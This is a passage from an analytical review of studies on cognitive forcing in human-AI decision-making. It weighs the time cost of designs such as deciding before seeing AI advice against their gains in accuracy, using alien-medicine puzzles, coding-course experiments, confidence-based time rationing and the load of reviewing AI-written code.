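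If the coding was reversed, the study is more favorable to forcing than its unadjusted tests suggest. The assumptions group would have been accurate 67% of the time, compared with 48% without forcing, and the difference would be significant. But the reversal is an inference, and other figures in the appendix are also inconsistent. The appendix gives a p-value of .06 for the 9-point gap between the assumptions group and the group that did both exercises, but .33 for the 19-point gap between the assumptions group and the group without forcing. Because the groups are similar in size, the larger gap should not have a much higher p-value.

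A correction or a reanalysis of the data could resolve this. Until then, the paper isn't good evidence that the assumptions question improves or harms accuracy compared with no forcing. The uneven dropout discussed earlier could also have distorted the comparison.

### Students learning to code

In programming, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, looked for a benefit that appears later, when students no longer have the AI. They recruited 82 undergraduates from a data structures course and assigned 10 or 11 to each of eight conditions, balanced by scores on an earlier test. In the baseline condition, students saw the AI's code and an explanation immediately. The other groups had to do something first:

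| Technique | What students did before they could use the code |
|---|---|
| Typing over | Typed over every line of the AI's code while reading explanations |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines of code in the right order, with the right indentation |
| Error hunt | Found and fixed three or four errors that the AI had inserted |
| Pseudocode | Turned an outline of the solution into working code |
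| Explaining | Answered three to five questions about parts of the code |
| Step by step | Chose what should happen next before each new line appeared |
| Tracing | Followed the code line by line and predicted the values of variables |

Students used their technique on four tasks, filled in the NASA-TLX and then wrote two similar programs without AI. The researchers had prepared the AI's solutions in advance and treated them as correct, so the study measured learning rather than overreliance.

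Completion time averaged 596 seconds at baseline, 914 with the step-by-step technique, 1,033 with typing over and 1,055 with the code puzzle. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures cover one task or all four, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. The code puzzle took about 1.8 times as long as the baseline, and the step-by-step technique about 1.5 times as long.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared seven techniques with the baseline, so they required a p-value below 0.007 instead of the usual 0.05. The added time for the code puzzle and for typing over met this threshold, but the added time for the step-by-step technique did not (p = 0.029). Each group had only 10 or 11 students, so missing the threshold is weak evidence that the step-by-step technique added little time.

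The workload results were less clear. The paper reports three increases over the baseline on individual NASA-TLX scales, but only one met the 0.007 threshold. Physical demand averaged 60.0 with pseudocode, a technique that made students type more, and 36.4 at baseline (p = .005). It averaged 65.7 with typing over, but individual ratings varied more and the difference did not meet the threshold (p = .015). Frustration averaged 72.7 with the error hunt and 46.7 at baseline, a difference that also did not meet the threshold (p = .035).

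Students who had used the step-by-step technique averaged 58.3 on the later programs, and those who had done code puzzles or tracing averaged 54.1, compared with 31.5 for the baseline group. These gaps are large, but none was significant even at the usual 0.05 level. Scores within each group varied widely, and a few strong students could have raised a group's average considerably. Kazemitabaar and colleagues estimated that they would need 153 students for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. That calculation assumes the observed effect was close to the true one, and small studies often overestimate effects.

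Their second study gives a reason for caution. It tested revised versions of the step-by-step and tracing techniques on 42 students, who each used both techniques and the baseline. The step-by-step version now required written answers instead of multiple choice, and the tracing version asked about larger blocks of code and had students explain them.

| | Baseline | Step by step | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
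| Average completion time | 471 seconds | 857 seconds | 1,251 seconds |
| Average workload | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Temporal demand | 55.2 | 62.9 | 75.2 |
| Later score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |

The differences in time were significant, although the reported test covers only 30 of the 42 students. Later scores did not differ significantly (p = .150). The step-by-step technique, which had the highest average score in the first study, scored slightly below the baseline in the second and took 1.8 times as long. Tracing had the highest score but took almost 2.7 times as long. Students wrote whole programs in the first study's test but filled in three to five missing lines in the second's, which may have made differences in understanding harder to detect.

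Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favor the step-by-step technique, partly because students' confidence matched their later performance better with it. The correlation was 0.26 (p = .017), compared with 0.16 at baseline and 0.15 with tracing, neither of which was significant. However, the differences between the three correlations are small, and the researchers did not test them. With 42 students, a correlation of 0.26 would give a p-value of about .10. The reported .017 fits 84 results, so the analysis seems to have counted each student's two test tasks separately.

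The other argument for the step-by-step technique is that it didn't significantly raise workload, with an average rating less than a point above the baseline. But students were rating specifically how hard it was to understand the AI's code. A student who has just worked out what the next line should do may find that line easy to understand, even if working it out was hard. The rating could therefore leave out much of the effort that the forcing step added.

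Students' overall workload, temporal demand (how rushed they felt) and frustration were higher with tracing than at baseline. Their mental demand and effort were about the same, which is a poor result for a technique meant to make them think.

### Work for the task and work for the interface

Forced work is easiest to justify when people would have to do it anyway to complete the task well. A writer needs a position, a reviewer needs to know a plan's assumptions and a programmer needs to decide what the next step should do. The tentative-answer chatbot, the assumptions question and the step-by-step technique all require this kind of work. Other designs make people do work that these tasks don't require, such as holding down four keys, reopening a reply every 15 seconds or retyping code that is already on the screen.

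Participants' comments broadly support this distinction. Five of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed started with the draft and gave the plan less attention. The forcing questions led people to examine steps they had skipped and often to return to the source material. One interviewee, who had been unsure how to start checking a draft, realized that the AI had assumed access to information that the source didn't contain. By contrast, one of the students who typed over the AI's code called the technique "extremely annoying", and others found it tedious or repetitive.

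Some forced work also replaces work people would have chosen to do. After receiving the code, students in the baseline group ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.3 for the pseudocode group and 0.6 for the tracing group. Those groups had already run or traced the code as part of the technique. A count of the extra steps would leave out this saving, which completion time includes.

Many designs mix the two kinds of work. A minimum prompt length led one of Chen and Gero's participants to think harder and develop more of their own points, while others padded their prompts to reach it. The code puzzle made students work out how a program fits together, but it sometimes required an exact order for lines that could have gone in any order. The error hunt was meant to teach debugging, but six of the 11 students who used it found the inserted errors confusing, and some said the hints gave away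 the corrections.

However, making people do useful work did not reliably produce a measurable benefit. The tentative-answer chatbot did not significantly improve recall, and the step-by-step technique did not significantly improve later scores. The timer did improve recall, even though it mostly made people manage the interface. What people could do after the forcing step may matter as much as the step itself. Chen and Gero found the clearest gains in memory when the chatbot never supplied a complete answer, so people had to put the paragraph together themselves.

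Even a relevant question only adds interface work if the user has already answered it. Two people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed saw little benefit in the assumptions question, and such complaints typically arose when the AI's reasoning already seemed clear. A student who used the tracing technique wanted a "skip button", which would have saved time on straightforward code but also let students skip parts they wrongly thought they understood.

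## What accuracy does the added time buy?

A forcing step is worth its time only if it reduces mistakes enough, so researchers have to measure accuracy and time in the same experiment. They can then plot each design with average time per case on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The best position is the top left, where people are both fast and accurate. One design is strictly better than another if it is more accurate without being slower, or faster without being less accurate.

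If a forcing design is more accurate than immediate advice but slower, the choice between them depends on the value of the time and the harm from mistakes. Suppose forcing adds 10 seconds per case and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. People then get one more right answer per 50 cases on average, which takes 500 seconds of added time.

People can also trade speed for accuracy under any design, just by taking more care. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, illustrate this with a curve for quick choices between two options. People who answer within 200 milliseconds are guessing, so they are right half the time. The curve's formula gives an accuracy of about 80% at 400 milliseconds, 91% at 600 and 95% at 800. The first extra 200 milliseconds adds about 30 percentage points, the next adds 11 and the third adds 4.

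A forcing design might only move people along a speed-accuracy curve, in which case asking them to slow down could work just as well. Or it might raise the whole curve, so that people are more accurate in the same amount of time. Researchers need at least two points per design to distinguish these possibilities, which they can get by testing each design with and without time pressure.

### The alien puzzles

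Swaroop and colleagues did this in two experiments published in 2024, using the puzzles about sick aliens described earlier. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct medicine that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. Half the puzzles were easy and half were hard, though they looked alike.

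The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations alone would have averaged a score of 0.70. It also gave a short explanation that participants could check against the rules. Participants worked unaided, with immediate advice, with a decide-first design or with a random mix of the three. The on-screen countdowns described earlier created the time pressure.

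The table leaves out the random mix. Overreliance here is the share of cases in which people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or only second-best.

| | Score, no timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (159 people)** | | | | | | |
| Unaided | 0.58 | 63 | | 0.59 | 41 | |
| Immediate advice | 0.74 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 39 | 0.56 |
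| Decide-first | 0.75 | 65 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 56 | 0.42 |
| **Second experiment (316 people)** | | | | | | |
| Unaided | 0.66 | 86 | | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Immediate advice | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Decide-first | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

In the first experiment, deciding first added 17 seconds per puzzle with or without the timer. Both increases in time were significant, but the score gains of one and three points were not. The figures without a timer are less reliable because of the carry-over from timed blocks discussed earlier.

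The second experiment avoided this problem by using either a timer for the whole 20-minute session or no timer. Without the timer, people who decided first took 3 seconds longer and scored two points higher than people with immediate advice, but neither difference was significant. Under the timer, people with immediate advice sped up by 35 seconds and people who decided first by 24, so deciding first took 14 seconds longer, a significant difference (p = .02). Overreliance was significantly lower with the decide-first design (p = .04), but the scores still differed by only two points, which was not significant.

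Immediate advice therefore beat unaided work outright in both experiments. Decide-first was slightly more accurate than immediate advice but, under time pressure, much slower. If the two-point gain is real, each extra point took 150 seconds without time pressure and 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, with it.

Immediate advice probably saved time because people could check the AI's medicine against the rules instead of looking for one themselves. Checking this way also explains some of the overreliance, since a second-best medicine passes the check. But the timers may have inflated the time difference. The suggested time was up to 80 seconds in total for deciding first and 60 for immediate advice, so people who decided first had less reason to hurry.

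The second experiment gives two points for each design, which allows a rough test of whether deciding first improved accuracy beyond the effect of the extra time. With immediate advice, people scored 0.74 in 41 seconds and 0.77 in 76 seconds. A straight line between those points gives a score of about 0.75 at 55 seconds, and people who decided first scored 0.76 in that time. So a good part of their tiny gain over the faster immediate-advice score could have come from taking longer. This is only a hint, because the points come from different groups and the differences are well within the margin of error.

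### What 20 minutes would yield

Someone with more cases than time may care most about how many they get right before the session ends. Under time pressure, the second experiment's averages imply these totals for 20 minutes (1,200 seconds):

- Immediate advice: 1,200 / 41 = 29.3 puzzles, and 29.3 × 0.74 = 21.7 points.
- Decide-first: 1,200 / 55 = 21.8 puzzles, and 21.8 × 0.76 = 16.6 points.

Deciding first therefore loses about five points, nearly a quarter of the total. To make up that loss at 55 seconds per puzzle, people would need an accuracy of 0.99. A gain of two percentage points in accuracy makes up for only about one extra second per puzzle.

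Without a timer, the totals are almost equal, at 12.2 points with immediate advice and 12.0 with the decide-first design. Deciding first still yields more points than working without AI, which yields 9.2 points without a timer and 13.9 with one.

These totals are estimates made by dividing one group average by another. A group's true average total could differ somewhat because fast people finish many more puzzles than slow ones.

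### When mistakes are costly

Counting points treats a mistake as a missed opportunity and nothing worse. A wrong prescription can do more harm than a right one does good, so suppose each error costs *k* times what a right answer is worth. If *a* is accuracy and *t* is the time per case, the value produced per second is:

(*a* − *k*(1 − *a*)) / *t*

*A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, a paper on the best time to stop gathering evidence, uses a similar measure called the reward rate. It is the average reward minus the cost of gathering evidence, divided by the total time per decision.

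The two designs are equally good when (0.74 − 0.26*k*) / 41 = (0.76 − 0.24*k*) / 55. Multiplying out gives 40.7 − 14.3*k* = 31.2 − 9.8*k*, so *k* is about 2.1. Deciding first produces more value than immediate advice only if the loss from an error is greater than that.

| Cost of an error (*k*) | Value in 20 minutes, immediate advice | Value in 20 minutes, decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 16.6 |
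| 1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −8.8 | −4.4 |

The last two rows show a limit that the break-even figure leaves out. Once an error counts for more than about 2.8 times as much as a right answer, work with immediate advice does more harm than good. For the decide-first design, the threshold is about 3.2. Above that, the decide-first design looks better mainly because people complete fewer cases and so do less damage, and stopping the work would be better still. Deciding first is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range where *k* is between about 2.1 and 3.2. Where mistakes are far more harmful than that, neither design would be accurate enough with this AI and these users.

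The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that the average score equals the probability of a right answer. But a score of 0.74 includes half points for second-best medicines. Counting those choices as full errors, or as harmless, would change the break-even.

It also assumes no penalty for unfinished cases, which may be reasonable for aliens but not for patients in an emergency room. If an unfinished case loses as many points as a right answer earns, each completed case is worth one point more and the break-even rises to about 5.3. If people need 30 seconds to move to the next case under either design, the added 14 seconds are a smaller share of the time per case and the break-even falls to about 1.8.

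Penalties for errors might also change how people behave. In an experiment in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, participants had a fixed budget of steps, earned coins for right answers, and lost coins or steps for wrong ones. They adjusted how much evidence they gathered when these rewards and penalties changed. The alien puzzles had no such penalty. With one, people given immediate advice might have checked it more carefully, which would have raised both their accuracy and their time.

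People also differ in how much a mistake matters to them. *Investigating decision rules with a new experimental design* adapts models of decision-making from Bogacz and colleagues that include a weight for accuracy relative to the speed of reward, and this weight is assumed to differ between people. A doctor, a patient and a hospital manager could accept all the figures above and still disagree about which design is better.

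### How real is the gain in accuracy?

The most doubtful assumption is that deciding first raised accuracy at all. Judging by the standard errors, its true effect on accuracy under time pressure could plausibly be anywhere from a two-point loss to a six-point gain. With a six-point gain, the break-even falls to about 1.3. With no effect, deciding first does better only when errors are so harmful that neither design is worth using.

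The drop in overreliance was much clearer than the gain in score. Overreliance fell by 15 points under time pressure, but it is measured only on the 40% of puzzles where the AI's answer was not the best, so people stopped giving the AI's inferior answer on 6% of all puzzles. If they had replaced it with the best medicine every time, and if the fall had been equal for wrong and second-best advice, the score would have risen by about 4.5 points. The observed gain was less than half of that. Some people may have replaced one bad answer with another, or also rejected good advice, as people seem to have done in the meal experiment.

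Swaroop and colleagues suggest a possible reason why forcing added little. Logic puzzles require everyone to reason deliberately, so people may already have been thinking hard even when they received advice immediately. Forcing could improve accuracy more in tasks that people normally do without much thought.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a task more open to snap judgments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right for 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half the pairs and only on request for the rest. They requested it for 27% of the pairs where it was optional. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. On pairs that the AI judged correctly, people were slightly less accurate when advice was on request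 (p = .049).

In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 92.3% with immediate advice, and the difference was again not significant. They did better than with immediate advice when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the reverse of what forcing usually aims for.

The breakdown of decisions suggests why. People switched to wrong advice in 0.9% of all cases. In another 1.9%, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice never appeared and nothing prompted them to think again. In total, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of cases, compared with 2.1% when advice was immediate. The AI was wrong for only three of the 40 pairs each person saw in each condition, so these figures rest on few cases.

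Kokje and colleagues listed accuracy and agreement with the AI as outcomes, but not time, so we can't compare the accuracy of their designs with the time they took. Showing advice only when it is needed could save time because people would have less to read. If so, it could be the better design even with no gain in accuracy.

### Single scores for speed and accuracy

Researchers sometimes combine speed and accuracy into one number so that they don't have to state how much each mistake matters. The simplest such measure is the rate correct score, the number of correct answers per unit of time, which is what the 20-minute totals measure. Inverse efficiency divides time by accuracy, so lower scores are better. In an example from *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021), someone who averages 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 900 / 0.9 =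 1,000 milliseconds.

These two scores usually agree, but they can differ because the rate correct score uses the time of every answer, while inverse efficiency uses only the times of correct ones. If people are especially slow on the cases they get wrong, a design with many mistakes looks better on inverse efficiency than on the rate correct score.

The balanced integration score combines accuracy and time, weighting each by how much it varies. Researchers express each measure in standard deviations from its average across the whole sample, then subtract the time figure from the accuracy figure, so a higher score is better.

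Here are rough versions of all three for the second alien experiment. The balanced scores are estimates based on the published standard errors, with about 46 people per condition. They show how far each design leads or trails the other.

| | Immediate advice, no timer | Decide-first, no timer | Immediate advice, timer | Decide-first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per minute | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
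| Inverse efficiency (seconds) | 98.7 | 100.0 | 55.4 | 72.4 |
| Balanced score | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.62 | −0.62 |

With a timer, immediate advice does better on all three scores. Without one, it does slightly better on the first two and slightly worse on the third. The differences without a timer are far too small to matter, but they show that the better option can depend on the formula.

This is because each formula implicitly gives time a different weight, which nobody chose. When accuracy is divided by time, a design that takes 10% longer has to be 10% more accurate to score the same, which is a lot when people are already right three-quarters of the time. The balanced score instead bases the weight on the spread between people. Speed varied a great deal among people without a timer, so one point of accuracy (0.01) offset about 2.8 seconds. People with a timer worked at more similar speeds,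 so a point offset only about 1.6 seconds.

For the same reason, researchers can't compare balanced scores from different studies. Vandierendonck points out that every sample averages zero, however well or badly its members perform. Inverse efficiency has drawn criticism too. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, which examined tests of people's sense of number, found that inverse efficiency followed response time much more closely than accuracy. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* objects that there is no way to know whether speed and accuracy influence it equally. According to Vandierendonck, the researchers who introduced inverse efficiency warned against using it when people may be trading speed against accuracy, which forcing encourages them to do.

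Experts also disagree about whether any of these scores can remove the effect of a change in caution alone. In most of Vandierendonck's simulations, none of them could. Liesefeld and Janczyk attribute this to mistakes in the analysis, and ran new simulations in which people became more cautious but no more able. The balanced score differed significantly in 6.7% of these simulated experiments, close to the 5% expected by chance. A score that Vandierendonck had proposed differed significantly in 85%. Both scores add rescaled accuracy and time, but Vandierendonck's rescales them using the spread across one person's individual answers, while the balanced score uses the spread across averages.

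Even if Liesefeld and Janczyk are right, a score that cancels out caution is only partly useful for research on forcing, because designers often want people to become more cautious. Such a score can help show whether a design improved accuracy at a given speed, but not whether the extra care was worth the time. To judge that, it is better to report accuracy and time separately and let readers apply their own value of *k*.

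### Which stage to hurry

A decide-first design has two stages that a designer could shorten, the first answer and the final decision, and the effects may differ. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each stage separately in spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

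Saving time in the second stage is therefore risky. People who have just worked out an answer need a reason to give it up, and if they have only a few seconds to look at the AI's suggestion, they may keep their own answer even when it is wrong. The design would then take nearly as much time as before and lose some of the benefit of the AI. The alien experiments can't show whether this happened, because they applied time pressure to both stages at once.

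Time pressure doesn't always reduce reliance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI assistance in pathology, measured average reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 judgments in each condition. The difference is small, but it matches the rise in overreliance on immediate advice in the second alien experiment.

### Heavy reliers and everyone else

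Some people may gain much more accuracy from the added time than the average participant does. Swaroop and colleagues explored this in the random-mix condition of their second experiment, where each participant received all three kinds of assistance. They split participants into halves by how much they overrelied on the AI. Under time pressure, deciding first raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 70% for those who overrelied more, compared with 55% when they got advice immediately. On easy puzzles, deciding first slowed them down without a clear gain. The half who overrelied less were about as accurate with either design, and mostly took longer when they had to decide first.

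Across the whole random-mix condition, people under time pressure took 43 seconds with immediate advice and 66 seconds when they decided first. If those times also held for heavy reliers on hard puzzles, and deciding first raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points, it would still earn them fewer points per minute (0.64 compared with 0.77). But the break-even penalty for a mistake would fall substantially, to about 0.4 of the value of a right answer, so deciding first would score higher even if a mistake lost only half as many points as a right answer earned.

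The evidence for this gain is thin. About 46 people were in the random-mix condition with a timer, so roughly 23 were heavy reliers. At their pace, each would have seen only about four or five hard puzzles with each kind of assistance. Splitting people by reliance may also exaggerate the gain, because those who happened to accept a lot of bad immediate advice were more likely to count as heavy reliers, and accepting it also lowered their accuracy with immediate advice.

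In a follow-up a year later, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, the same team (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) first looked for a quick way to identify heavy reliers. They gave 147 people a few puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. After two such puzzles, they could predict with 92% accuracy who would be a heavy relier.

They then used the 2024 data to work out which assistance suited each kind of person and puzzle. Surprisingly, the plan never made people who relied heavily on the AI decide first. It gave them immediate advice when the AI was confident and no advice when it was uncertain. Everyone else got immediate advice, except on easy puzzles where the AI was confident. On those, they decided first. In the main experiment, 526 people worked for 20 minutes under a timer. After two test puzzles, each person got the personalized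 plan, the plan meant for the other group, immediate advice every time, or a random mix.

| | Heavy reliers: score compared with AI alone | Seconds per puzzle | Others: score compared with AI alone | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized plan | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Plan for the other group | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Immediate advice | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
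| Random mix | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

For heavy reliers, the personalized plan raised the score by six points over immediate advice and added only 1.5 seconds, a far larger gain for the added time than deciding first produced in 2024. But the AI in this experiment counted as uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong. A real system would sometimes be confidently wrong, and the plan would then show the wrong answer to the people most likely to accept it.

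Participants who did not rely heavily on the AI took seven seconds longer with their personalized plan than with immediate advice and were no more accurate. Across all participants, the average score was the same with personalized and immediate advice. These results suggest that giving personalized plans only to heavy reliers would have worked better than giving them to everyone.

The extra time was also associated with more effort. In both experiments, people who relied less on the AI reported putting significantly more effort into the task, or caring more about it, than people who relied on it heavily.

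Early forcing may have benefits that appear later, though the evidence is an exploratory comparison of two experiments. In the first, everyone spent ten minutes with a random mix that included deciding first and working alone. Afterwards, people outside the heavy-relier group accepted wrong advice only 22% of the time, whichever kind of assistance they then had. In the second, the mix lasted about six minutes, and people outside the heavy-relier group who then got the personalized plan accepted wrong advice 41% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that six minutes was too short for people to get into the habit of checking the AI. The two experiments also used different methods to identify heavy reliers, so this explanation needs a direct test. If the habit does last, part of the benefit of deciding first would appear on later puzzles where people see the advice immediately, and comparing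 time and score puzzle by puzzle would wrongly attribute that part to immediate advice.

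## When would the time do more good if used another way?

A forced minute is worth spending when the loss it prevents is greater than the effort it takes plus the value of the best other use of that minute. This is a stricter test than asking whether forcing improves accuracy, because a step can prevent some mistakes while taking time that would have prevented more mistakes elsewhere. For an average case, the step is worth adding if

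*e* × *c* × *A* − (1 − *e*) × *w* × *B* > *t* × *v* + *f*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *e* | Share of cases in which the AI is wrong |
| *c* | Extra share of those errors that people catch because of the step |
| *A* | Loss from accepting an AI error |
| *w* | Extra share of right AI answers that people wrongly overturn |
| *B* | Loss from overturning a right answer |
| *t* | Minutes the step adds |
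| *v* | Value of a minute in its best other use |
| *f* | Cost of the effort people feel |

Suppose an insurer's AI is wrong about 10% of claims. A forcing step leads staff to catch another 20% of its errors, saving $50 each, and to overturn another 2% of its correct answers, each of which costs $10 to fix. The step saves 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 − 0.9 × 0.02 × $10 = $0.82 per claim. If it adds half a minute, a minute of staff time is worth $1 on other work, and the extra effort costs 10 cents, the total cost is $0.60 and the step is worthwhile. If a backlog makes each minute worth $2, the total cost rises to $1.10, which is more than the step saves.

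Pay is only a rough guide to *v*. A minute is worth little if staff would otherwise be idle, and much more than their wage if other people are waiting for them. Its value can also change over a shift. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) analyzes a similar problem for officials who can override a scoring system only a limited number of times. They should use an override only when the gain is greater than the value of saving it for later, which depends on how much time and how many overrides they have left. A reviewer with limited minutes for careful checking faces much the same problem.

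### Sharing out a fixed amount of time

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how to divide a fixed amount of time among decisions when the AI's answer is already on the screen. They were concerned about anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and don't move far enough from it.

In their model, someone predicting whether a student will pass a class combines the student's data, the AI's prediction and their own prior belief. Each source gives odds in favor of a pass, and the person multiplies them:

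odds of a pass = (odds from the data)ᵅ × (odds from the AI)ᵝ × (prior odds)ᵞ

A rational person gives each source its proper weight, so all three exponents are 1. An anchored person gives the AI too much weight, so β is greater than 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, the data favor a fail by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction should count 2 to 1 in favor of a pass. If β is 1, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, and the person predicts a fail. If β is 2, the odds are 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, and the person predicts a pass, as the AI did.

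Agreement with the AI rises with β, so the researchers used agreement to measure anchoring. For the first experiment, they recruited 47 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told them the AI was 85% accurate, and gave them 15 practice cases. Each worker then made predictions about 36 students, using the AI's prediction and ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early, so the extra time was also an imposed wait. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to create errors that workers had a good chance of spotting.

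People disagreed with the eight reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In a linear fit across all four time limits, disagreement rose by about 1 percentage point per second, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 1.8. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10% at every time limit.

Spending 25 seconds instead of 10 on each of the 36 students takes nine more minutes. At these rates, people would catch about 1.5 more of the planted errors, or one for every six extra minutes. If they could spend the extra time only on the eight students with planted errors, they would catch one more for about every 80 extra seconds.

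Nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so Rastogi and colleagues used the AI's confidence as a guide. They assumed that more time never lowers accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and never raises accuracy when its confidence is high. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and divide the remaining time among the low-confidence ones.

The second half of the assumption means that more thought can't help. The reasoning is that people with no time will take the AI's answer, and where the AI is better than they are, extra time mostly gives them a chance to reject a right answer. The minimum time could in theory be zero, but the researchers suggest keeping it above zero in case the AI's confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

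In a test of the policy, 479 workers each made predictions about 40 students. The workers saw ten facts about each student and the AI used only seven, so they had information it lacked. The policy gave them 10 seconds when the AI was confident, which happened in half of the cases, and 25 seconds when it wasn't.

| Group | Average seconds per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy when the AI was unconfident and wrong |
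|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on AI confidence | 17.5 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on AI confidence, with the confidence shown | 17.5 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was about the same in all four groups with AI. The policy helped in the cases it was meant for, but only when people also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. No group had both this information and equal time, so the information alone may have produced the gain.

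The AI was right about 60% of the students and 70% of those it was confident about, so it must have been wrong about roughly ten of the 20 others. A seven-point gain on those ten of the 40 students should raise overall accuracy by nearly two points, but the group that saw the confidence level was only 0.4 points more accurate than the group with equal time. People may have lost some accuracy on the other students, though differences this small could also be noise.

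When the AI was confident, people who had 10 seconds and no explanation agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. The policy relies on the shorter time raising agreement. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they could examine only its weakest predictions at length. If so, the time people get for one decision affects how they make the others, which the model doesn't account for.

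The unaided group matched the accuracy of the best AI-assisted group, but it had 25 seconds per student, while the AI-assisted group had an average of 17.5. The AI seems to have allowed similar accuracy in 30% less time.

### One hundred cases and 25 minutes

Good flags could make rationing much more effective. Suppose an AI has answered 100 cases, 10 of them wrongly, and a reviewer has 25 minutes to check them. If the reviewer spends 15 seconds on every case, they catch 2 errors and overturn 1.8 right answers. If they instead spend 75 seconds on each of 20 flagged cases, which contain 6 of the errors, they catch 3 errors and overturn 0.7 right answers.

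| Use of the 25 minutes | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 flagged cases with 6 errors | 3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 flagged cases with 2 errors | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 flagged cases with 1 error | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

The last two rows assume the reviewer still catches half of the errors in the flagged cases and overturns 5% of the right answers. Twenty cases picked at random would contain two errors on average, so flags no better than chance give a slightly worse result than spreading the time evenly. Flags could be worse than chance, and therefore do harm, if the AI is most confident about the cases it misunderstands.

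The flags have to catch more errors if missed errors do more harm. If accepting an error is five times as harmful as overturning a right answer, spreading the time evenly is worth 5 × 2 − 1.8 = 8.2 units. To match that, the flagged cases have to contain at least 3.6 errors, compared with 2.2 when the two mistakes are equally harmful. The threshold rises because the reviewer never looks at the other 80 cases, so every error in them gets through.

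In this example, the error rate in the flagged cases is three times the average. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the error rate in the low-confidence cases was only about 1.25 times the average (50% compared with 40%), which may be one reason their policy achieved so little.

### More cases, less review

The reviewer could also use the 25 minutes to finish more cases. If another 25 cases take a minute each and the reviewer accepts the AI's answers, 22.5 will be right and 2.5 wrong. Reviewing the flagged cases is a better use of the time only if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the review time is spread evenly over all 100 cases, the threshold is about eight times. Finishing more cases is therefore better when there is a backlog and errors do little harm.

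Software teams increasingly face this choice, because AI writes code faster than people can check it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the company Faros AI on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, but their review time rose by 91% and the average pull request grew by 154%. Those teams may also have differed from others in ways besides AI use, and the recorded review time can include hours when a change is waiting for someone to open it.

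Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In a survey reported in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing AI-written code typically takes three to four times as long as generating it. This estimate compares two stages of AI-assisted work, so it doesn't show that review takes longer than it used to.

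When reviewers are the bottleneck, a minute added to one review delays everything behind it in the queue. So more AI output raises *v*, but it doesn't make the average change more likely to be wrong. It is therefore harder to justify forcing reviewers to stop and think about every change, and good flags become more valuable.

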